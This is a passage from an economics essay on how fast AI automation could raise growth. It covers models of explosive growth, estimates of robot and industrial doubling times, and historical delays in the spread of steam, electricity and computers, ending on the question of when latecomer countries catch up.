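where s is the share of GDP that pays for those tasks. With s at one half, this gives the ceilings in the table above. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive programming would add only about 0.9% at an elasticity of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive tasks at a third of GDP. Automating those would raise output by less than a fifth at 0.3, by half at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75.

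Their simulations of the future add a feedback loop: automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. For about 75 years, there is no visible difference between a future where the last few tasks are eventually automated and one where they never are.

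In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti see the two versions as extremes. Even at 10% growth, output takes about seven years to double, and a leader six months ahead produces only about 5% more than a follower on the same path.

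These simulations can't show whether AI would race ahead of industry, because a single process automates both research and ordinary production. They exclude a software intelligence explosion on existing chips. Charles Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published through the Anthropic Institute. Its model concentrates on cognitive work up to 2030. In the most modest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

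### When would growth become explosive?

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year. Whether automation could cause it depends on whether machines take over production, research or both.

If machines can do all production, output is roughly AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. An economy that reinvests a constant share of its output then grows exponentially even without technological progress. If A also rises, growth is faster than exponential. Machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people, but Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain in *The Economics of p(doom)* that capital alone can sustain growth only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. They expect growth after full automation to approach 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement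 in general computing hardware.

Automating research while people still do the production has a less certain effect, which again depends on r, the return to research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole, far below the figures for software. At that value, automated research wouldn't keep accelerating growth by itself.

Automating mental work first could still cause a temporary burst in output. If AI software were as efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. Some of them could work on robots. The most important objection to applying the weak-link calculations to a long period is that they hold physical work fixed, while AI may shorten the wait for machines that can do it.

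If machines take over both production and research, the conditions for explosive growth are fairly easy to meet. With r at 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates as long as doubling every input that the economy can build multiplies output by at least 1.6. Output would not fully double, because the economy can't build more land or other natural resources. But Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5%, so the economy should stay above this threshold for some time. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will happen this century, but caution against high confidence in that estimate.

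Trammell and Korinek also describe a case between partial and full automation, in which machines can build more machines but cannot yet replace people in consumer services such as childcare. If machines and people remained complements in those services, the number of factories and robots could grow quickly while household consumption grew slowly. A country could therefore build a huge industrial base without a similar rise in living standards.

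The optimists' and sceptics' models are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cheaply automating 90% of tasks would multiply output a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If those tasks earn 90% of income, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 2.7-fold increase at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. Using 0.5 instead raises the result to tenfold, and also letting displaced workers move to the remaining tasks raises it to a hundredfold. Evidence on the elasticity and on whether workers can move would do more to settle the disagreement than a new model.

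### How long could robots take?

Even full automation might not produce explosive growth if it took long enough. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a 10,000-fold rise in world output spread evenly over 80 years would be growth of about 12% a year, which wouldn't count as explosive. They consider the difficulty of robotics one of the better reasons to expect such a slow transition, but think the longest plausible delay is 30 to 40 years.

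Growth would probably be uneven over time, because automating the last tasks raises output most. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, capital is abundant and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output grows by 2% in the first year, but by 23% in the year when the automated share rises from 90% to 91%.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which physical work is automated about 80 years after mental work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, and do well at things people find hard, such as mathematics. The paper adds this to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AGI can do any human task with enough compute. In the example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing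 an hour of mental work.

The economy needs 10 times its starting compute to automate all mental work and 100 million times its starting compute to automate all physical work. Bara assumes that compute grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, or about 22% with annual compounding. Mental work then becomes fully automatable after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.1 years.

The long gap comes from combining the ten-million-fold difference in cost with slow growth in compute. The table keeps Bara's thresholds and changes only the growth rate.

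| Growth in compute | Years until AI can do all mental work | Years until AI can do all physical work | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% a year | 11.5 | 92.1 | 80.6 |
| 2.3 times a year | 2.8 | 22 | 19 |
| 3.3 times a year | 1.9 | 15.4 | 13.5 |
| 5 times a year | 1.4 | 11.4 | 10 |

Trammell and Korinek report that installed Nvidia computing power has doubled about every ten months for six years, or grown 2.3 times a year. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed for many AI abilities each year. Together these come to about 4.6 times a year, close to the last row. Such rates might not last a decade, since chip production would take up a growing share of the economy, so a gap of ten years is probably too short on these assumptions.

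Bara's thresholds are only illustrative. The example covers the work of about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing billions would take much longer. Bara also gives the world's AI capacity as 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but then uses 10²² operations per year. Converting the per-second figure to a yearly one would put the physical threshold less than six years away, even with 22% growth. The example shows how a difference in the computation required becomes a delay, but it can't be used to predict when robots will arrive.

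AI can raise output sharply even if robots take much longer to arrive. Bara uses a Cobb-Douglas function, so after mental work is automated, output grows at half the rate of compute, or about 10% a year. By the time robots could do all physical work, output would be about 3,000 times as large. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same dates, it would only double.

### What a single economy leaves out

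Most of these models contain only one economy. They can be used to estimate when growth would accelerate, and therefore how short doubling times might become, but not which countries would gain. A later section uses a model with different adoption lags to examine the effect on poor countries.

Because physical work would be the scarce input, having more of it could matter as much as leading in AI. In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, mental work earns half of all income at first, but only about 3% once there is 32 times as much of it, and physical work earns the rest. A country with many factories and skilled tradespeople could then gain more than the country that developed the AI, as long as it could buy or copy the technology. If the leader kept the technology to itself, that country might gain very little until it built its own.

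## How fast could automated industry grow?

Once robots can do most physical work, how fast output grows depends on how quickly factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used two rough methods to estimate that the number of robots would double about once a year. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used a more detailed method in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) and reached a similar figure for a whole automated economy. But he also finds that today's economy would need several years to reach that pace, and the AI explosion could be over by then.

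### From directed workers to robot factories

In Forethought's account, AI first directs human workers. Robots then take over physical work, including making robots. Eventually, nanotechnology allows very small machines to build almost anything.

Davidson and Hadshar think that AI directing human workers could, on its own, raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so AI coaching might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple it. Output might double again if office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work. Together these gains give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about ten. Forethought's summary suggests this could happen within a few years.

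The three gains may overlap, since some firms do well by employing the best workers. A bigger problem is that ten times the output would need far more steel, parts and electricity, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to build the mills and power stations that would supply them.

### Two estimates of the first robot doubling

For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines. Their preferred method compares the value of factories with what they make. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, the stock of equipment can double in about a year. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. (The essay prints both amounts in billions, but they must be trillions, since Binder,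 in the second part of his series, puts all American fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.)

They then adjust the two-year estimate. Superhuman management might shorten it by a factor of two to four, and running factories day and night should more than make up for the labour costs that the ratio leaves out. The time needed to build complex factories would lengthen it. They end up at roughly a year or less. But the ratio covers only manufacturing, and the mines, railways and power stations that new factories need would have to multiply too.

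The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the $100,000 includes only a small part of the factory's cost. Firms usually spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, firms would have to recover that cost in one year, which would make the factory cost per robot about ten times as large. Building factories in weeks would also cost much more than building them in a year or two. These corrections bring the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one year.

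Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. They end their appendix by suggesting a doubling time of "a few years", longer than the one year in their main text. If each doubling took three years, a six-month lag would produce a gap of only about 1.12 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 at one doubling a year.

### How far could growth speed up?

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Across the economy, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. Computer chips have improved far faster, and some chemicals and energy technologies more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

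If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. A thousandfold increase then takes 4.4 years, compared with ten at a constant growth rate. It would take two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and 5.8 years if the growth rate doubled after every five.

Extending these curves much further gives strange results. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as factories had ever made. With that many robots, their middle estimate of the doubling time is a few hours, and their most aggressive one is less than a second. They warn that other equipment may improve more slowly than robots. Energy production also starts from a much larger base. It already equals 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth,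 so about nine doublings would bring it to 5%. If costs halved with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks.

The doubling times of living things suggest another rough limit on how fast automated industry could grow. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but automated industry would also have to make computer chips.

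In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses energy to estimate the limit. In his example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day generates the energy used to make it in ten days. Today's panels take about a year to do the same. An economy that runs on the panels in his example can't grow by more than 10% a day, so it would take at least about a week to double. Binder sketches a system of light, short-lived panels that could double in roughly ten days to a month, even counting the factories that make them. It would need solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and he is less sure that robots and chips could multiply as quickly.

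### Calculating growth from input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts its estimate for current technology from official American data on what each industry buys from every other. The Census Bureau surveys firms every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the results into tables. The latest full tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. For example, the entry for aluminium smelting includes its purchases of electricity and ore. Other tables give the buildings and machines that each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

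Let x be a list of every industry's yearly output. Matrix A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods that replace worn-out capital, and B the stock of buildings and machines that it needs. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, output has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible growth rate, g, and the mix of industries that achieves it. The doubling time is about 0.69/g.

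Suppose an economy has one industry, which needs 80 cents' worth of buildings and machines for each dollar of yearly output. Producing that dollar uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of machinery. The remaining 50 cents can go into new buildings and machines, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 a year, and doubles in 1.1 years. If robots and chips add 8 cents to the equipment required, the rate falls to 0.57 and the doubling time rises to 1.2 years.

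Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce today, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment. They have little reason to reinvest much more while the supply of workers is limited, but robot workers would make it worthwhile.

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row adds a cost or delay to the row above. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns.

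| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | No stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

All of these figures assume full automation but no other new technology. Binder gets comparable results for other rich countries, so the potential for rapid growth isn't limited to the United States. He also expects production methods designed for robots to be considerably faster. A factory without people doesn't need offices, for instance, and machines that will soon be a tiny part of a growing economy don't need to last 30 years.

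### How sensitive is the result?

The cost of robots affects the result less than one might expect. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. He later wrote that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't significantly affect growth, but by his own figures the effect is fairly large, raising the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years with round-the-clock operation. Computing could cost even more than that, because he relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

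Construction delays also slow growth less than factory construction times suggest. Builders add materials gradually, so the average part waits for only about half the construction period. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one or two years. Even if buildings and other structures took about four years to build, for an average delay of two years, an economy working round the clock would double in about 17 months.

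Energy is a more serious constraint. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would do enormous damage to the climate. The energy row in the table only modestly accounts for this. When Binder models a full switch away from fossil fuels, the doubling time rises from 0.88 years to 1.4 with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, not counting construction delays or consumption. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage, which is too little for a reliable supply. In his later essay, he says an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

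How much a country reinvests could matter as much as when it starts. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He also considers two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. A one-year delay in starting would create the same gap.

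### Why the first doubling takes several years

The annual doubling applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States today, and basic metals make up 11 times the US share. Few autonomous factories exist, and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce.

Binder first illustrates the delay with a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The rest of the economy also gives it a share s of its output each year. If the sector grows at rate g and needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it becomes as large as the existing economy after

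T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

years. With 13% of output going to the automated sector, about the most that today's investment in physical capital would allow, the economy doubles in about five years. With 0.1%, it doubles in about 12. Halving the investment adds at most one doubling time to the wait, so a country could start with a rather small programme and still grow quickly later.

He then models 71 American industries, with a planner choosing where to invest and consumption never falling below today's level. He uses energy output as a proxy for the size of the economy, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build. Machinery and metals double within months. At today's operating hours, energy output doubles after 4.3 years, then again after another 1.9 years and another 1.5. Running everything round the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years. With a half-year construction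 delay and a 50% reinvestment rate as well, the first doubling again takes 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3.

This start-up period makes it more likely that industrial transformation will follow rapid AI progress rather than coincide with it. If AI levels off a year or two after robots become able to do all physical work, energy output won't yet have doubled. If AI keeps improving rapidly for five years or more, industry will already be growing fast and the two will overlap. During a first doubling that takes 4.3 years, a leader six months ahead produces on average only about 8% more energy than a follower on the same path. The gap in machinery would be much larger, and machinery determines how fast both countries can grow later.

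The start-up period could be longer or shorter than the model suggests. The model assumes a perfectly informed planner and begins when machines can already replace every worker. Real investors might hesitate, and robots might arrive long after AI can do mental work. But companies could also build many automated factories before full automation, and the model leaves out new technology that an AI explosion might produce.

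Binder's results also suggest that the tenfold gain from AI-directed workers would take more than a few years. Even with robots doing all the work, energy output in his model takes about five to eight years to grow eightfold. AI-directed people would need the same power stations and mines. They could reach ten times today's output sooner only if AI found ways to get far more from existing equipment.

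### How many robots are there now?

The number of robots is growing much more slowly than in either estimate. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), factories worldwide used 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but nearly a third of these made up for robots that went out of use. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) put installations in 2024 at 542,000, more than twice as many as a decade earlier. Shipments of professional service robots, which work in places such as warehouses, rose by 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000.

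This slow growth is weak evidence of how fast factories could make robots if demand were much higher. Most industrial robots can do only what engineers have programmed them to do, and the programming is often expensive, so firms buy them for a limited range of jobs. AI that could control any robot would make robots useful almost everywhere.

Humanoid robots are starting from a much smaller base. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in May 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 in total. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited by Binder, production could plausibly reach 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surges. Even if factories had made 100,000 in 2025 alone, production would have to double about every 11 months to reach 5 million a year in 2030, and about every eight months to reach 15 million. Epoch found that production of established types of robot took 10 to 16 months to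 double, so 15 million looks very optimistic. Binder's own model reaches 20 million robots about four years after full automation and hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

### Could something stop it?

Some physical tasks might be hard to automate, but Binder argues that people freed from other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needs people, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers. In his model, that much growth takes most of the first decade. This is a good reply to the weak-link argument for factories, provided that people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move to the factories.

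Binder's tables group products into broad industries, so they could also miss a shortage within one of them. Advanced chips are the most worrying case, because their factories are among the hardest to build and both the AI and the robots would need them. Binder doubts that chips would slow growth for long, since they make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he hasn't studied them in detail.

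Governments might also refuse to allow such rapid growth. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and a country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Forethought's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* summarises his view as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His argument about competition is fairly convincing against a worldwide ban, but it doesn't show that any country would grow at the maximum rate. Many countries already have planning rules that slow the construction of power stations, and similar rules could slow growth in all of these countries at once.

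Vasco Grilo (2026), reposting *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, as Binder's calculations are much better evidence of how fast automated industry could grow than of whether anyone will automate it fully. Binder says that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

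He is least worried about slow adoption. Since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he calls a few years of delay "a rounding error". That is reasonable for predicting when an industrial explosion might happen, but a few years matter a great deal for the order of the two explosions. A software explosion might last only a year or so. If firms then took three years to start building automated factories, followers could catch up in AI before the first industrial doubling was well under way.

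## Did earlier technologies transform industry at once or after a delay?

Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to have a large effect on productivity. Economists call them general purpose technologies because they have many uses, keep improving for a long time and work best in combination with other new technologies. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers it was about 30 years, from the late 1960s to the late 1990s. If AI follows the same pattern, industrial transformation will come long after rapid AI progress, but not all the reasons for the earlier delays apply to AI.

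### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock and supplied no more power than water did. Crafts estimated how much steam added to growth in output per worker by multiplying the growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that came from steam engines, then adding the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1850 and 1870, for instance, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year and 1.2% of national income came from steam engines, so the growth in steam power added about 0.06 percentage points a year. Cheaper power added another 0.06.

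The table shows his results in percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Stationary steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | None | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The 80-year delay ends at the start of the strongest period. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the paper, places the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Neither version counts indirect effects, which were probably small before 1850 because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Later engines may have helped factories to cluster in cities, and counting that effect would make the late peak higher.

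Steam power grew fairly fast for its time, doubling about every 14 years between 1760 and 1830. But it started from only 5,000 horsepower, so it took five doublings to match water power. Automated factories would also start from a very small base.

Part of the delay came from the engines. Watt's engine burned less than half as much coal as earlier ones for the same power, and high-pressure engines later cut this by another 60%. Textile mills couldn't run high-pressure engines economically until better boilers appeared in the early 1840s. Until then, water power was often good enough. In most places in the United States, steam became cheaper than water power for manufacturers only in the 1850s.

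Steam engines were still improving a great deal while industry adopted them, so steam was closer to a slow overlap than to a sequence. A country that had copied the best British engines of 1830 would have been well behind by 1870. A long delay between an invention and its effects doesn't give followers a chance to catch up if the invention keeps improving during that time.

### Electricity

American factories began to use electric motors in the mid-1880s, but steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for factory machinery around 1900. According to Devine (1983), electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and provided about 78% of the power in 1929.

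Productivity gains came quickly, but only after a long delay. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that output for a given amount of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few lucky inventions are unlikely to explain the increase.

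In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many factories first added electric motors to this system, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings that no longer had to support heavy shafts. Materials moved through the factory faster, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

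Many firms had good reason to wait, because their old factories still worked. If an old factory could make a part for $8, and a new one would cost $5 per part to run and $4 per part to build, the firm would lose money by replacing the old factory, even though the new one was more efficient. Electricity from large power companies also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. Those companies could build regional networks partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by individual towns.

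David and Wright attribute the productivity growth of the 1920s only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade before. Firms therefore had a stronger reason to save labour, and they also had money to invest and more high-school graduates to hire. The 40-year delay partly reflects when these conditions coincided, so it is hard to treat the delay as inherent to electricity.

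### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow said that you could see computers "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The historian Paul David proposed an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), comparing the slow gains from computers with those from early electrification. By the late 1980s, computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had spread through its factories by 1900.

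The paradox looks smaller when computers are compared with steam. Crafts cites estimates that computing and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990. This was half of that growth, and more than steam ever added in Britain. From 1996 to 2001, the equipment added 1.79 points a year, almost three-quarters of the total. The difference from steam is somewhat exaggerated because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts still suggests that people had expected too much of computers.

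Another explanation is that official statistics miss much of the investment that a new technology requires. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that firms have to train staff, redesign their work and develop new products before they can use such a technology well. National accounts record most of this as a cost, even though it creates lasting value.

For example, suppose a factory takes 10 of its 100 workers off production for a year to redesign the work and train the others. It produces 10% less with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new design then lets the 100 workers produce 20% more than they originally did, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. Both changes are exaggerated, the fall because the redesign wasn't counted as output and the rise because it wasn't counted as an input. A graph of this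 measurement error over time dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the missing assets from share prices. When an extra dollar of computer equipment is associated with an increase of more than a dollar in a firm's market value, they attribute the difference to adjustment costs and to accompanying investments such as training. They estimate that American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which would mean that official statistics understated annual productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points over that period.

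Some of the apparent delay was therefore a delay in the statistics. The same could happen with AI. GDP figures might show industrial transformation coming after rapid AI progress even though firms had begun to transform production while AI was still improving quickly. Counts of new robots and power stations would probably show the change sooner.

Share prices are a risky guide to AI investment, however. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that investors may already be paying for the later gains before firms have gone through the costly early stage. If so, the method would count training and reorganisation that firms haven't yet done. There is also some evidence from factories. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which early users of industrial AI first had disruptions to production, and most later saw improvements.

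### Was the Industrial Revolution a single acceleration?

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. When the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker has less of it to work with, so wages fall as population grows. The simplest version of their model is

log W = c + log A − α log L,

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, L is the number of workers and c is a constant. The larger α is, the more a shortage of land holds wages down.

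Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity had hardly changed over three centuries. Then wages and population began to rise together, which requires higher productivity. Using their full model, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They estimated the date of the first change from the data but chose 1810 themselves, so their results can't show that growth sped up in that decade.

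They estimate that production came to depend less on land, with α falling from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860. If the return on capital stayed the same, a doubling of the population would have cut wages by about 38% before 1760 and 27% in 1860. When they assume instead that α never changed, they estimate that productivity grew 16% a decade after 1800. Much of the Industrial Revolution's growth may therefore have come from needing less land, with only a modest rise in productivity growth as they measure it.

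The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* divides this history into two stages. Cities and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800 but were short of land. Around 1800, steam power let the economy replace land with coal, and growth accelerated sharply.

The dates fit less well. Coal already supplied about half the energy used in England and Wales in 1700 and almost four-fifths in 1800, when Britain had only 35,000 horsepower of steam engines. Most of that coal must have provided heat, so it was replacing firewood, and the land needed to grow it, well before steam engines mattered much. Steam made its largest contribution half a century later, mainly through railways.

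The evidence fits several staggered accelerations better than a single one. Crafts reports that the British economy grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. At those rates, output would double in about 116, 41 and 29 years. The essay calls this growth explosive, but it was far below the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu mean by the word. Even at the fastest of these rates, an economy six months ahead of another would have produced only about 1% more.

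The essay compares the limit that land once placed on growth with the limit that labour places on it now. If AI could replace workers as coal replaced woodland, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. AI's whole supply chain, including chip factories, data-centre construction and power stations, would have to run without workers. The essay says nobody has seriously estimated how much of the cost of AI services goes to labour, and that labour's share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s so far. It also says AI might speed up its own progress dramatically, but predicts that growth will rise only gradually because other capital takes time to build. In that case, rapid AI progress would come before industrial transformation.

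### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", are among those who infer from this history that AI's effects on industry will also take decades. People who hold this view argue that an invention needs suitable buildings, skills and ways of organising work, and that people can't create these much faster just because the invention is better. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) uses early electrified factories, which kept their steam-age layouts, to explain why AI's gains may lag too.

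The "normal technology" view is mainly about speed. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, its supporters give many reasons why replacing workers will be slow and difficult, but don't explicitly say that labour will keep its share of income. They could be right about the next few decades even if AI eventually does most work.

The argument is fairly strong for today's AI, which people still have to fit into their work, but it is harder to use it to estimate how many years the delay will last. David and Wright thought in 1999 that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but they warned against using the history of electricity to predict how computers would spread. Two technologies can follow similar curves by coincidence, and what happens next depends on decisions that firms and governments haven't yet made.

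### Which delays could AGI remove?

The main reply is that AGI could do much of the complementary work itself. In 1900, few engineers had designed a factory around separate motors, and each firm had to learn largely by trial and error. With AGI, a firm could have thousands of digital engineers design a new layout and test many versions in simulation. Once one factory had a working design, others could copy it, along with the AI managers that ran the factory. If robots did the physical work, the firm wouldn't have to retrain its staff either.

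Erdil and Besiroglu treat AI as a form of labour that an economy can produce through investment. In one of their simpler models, the computing needed to replace a worker costs about $15,000, and an economy that saves 20% of its output then grows by more than 30% a year. They find that a delay of a few years between investing in new AI workers and having them reduces growth only slightly.

This doesn't fully answer the case for slow diffusion. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. The model also gives the growth rate once the process is under way, so a delay might barely change that rate and still postpone the start by several years.

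Even with AGI, industrial transformation would have to wait for construction. Using nineteenth-century methods, Britain opened its first major railway line in 1830 and had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s. Damon Binder's model of automated industry already allows for construction delays, and its first doubling takes about four years.

Government approval could take longer than construction. Britain relied on many small electricity suppliers until Parliament created a central board in 1926, and most of the national grid was then built between 1929 and 1933. AGI might write a planning application in minutes, but a government could still take years to approve it.

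Energy and capital would also remain scarce for a while. Robot factories need power stations, and someone has to pay for both before either produces anything. By 1855, British railways had absorbed capital worth 30% of a year's GDP. AGI could make such projects cheaper to design and more profitable, so investors would probably commit more money to them. Cheaper factories would also give firms less reason to keep old ones. In the earlier example, the firm would replace its factory once the full cost of making a part in a new one fell below $8.

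If governments allow the construction, these delays seem more likely to add up to years than to decades. But there is no close historical comparison, because no earlier technology could improve itself or replace labour in general. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people had to design each better engine. Electric motors replaced some kinds of work but increased firms' demand for reliable, educated workers to do the rest.

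The old cases are a better guide to the years before AGI, and what firms do in those years could affect the later delay. A factory that installs sensors and keeps detailed digital records for today's AI may find it easier to add robots. But a factory that reorganises around people working with AI might have to rebuild again for robots, much as some factories that installed shared motors later had to replace them with separate ones.

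## When have latecomers caught up, and when have they fallen behind?

Steam, electricity and computers took decades to change industry even in the leading countries. They often took much longer elsewhere, and the income gap between countries grew wide. Yet Germany, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China all industrialised after Britain, and some of them overtook it.

### The Great Divergence

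Historians call the widening of income gaps between countries after about 1800 the Great Divergence. According to the blog ChatGDP, whose author funds work on growth in poor countries, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. Nobody has estimated Mali's income before 1950, so the 1800 figure uses estimates for West Africa. Today's figure adjusts for lower prices in Mali, and at market exchange rates the ratio is 45–50. British incomes had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's to widen the gap from five times to 25.

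*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) reports that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. The paper counts Japan, a latecomer that caught up, as Western, which makes catching up look rarer than it was.

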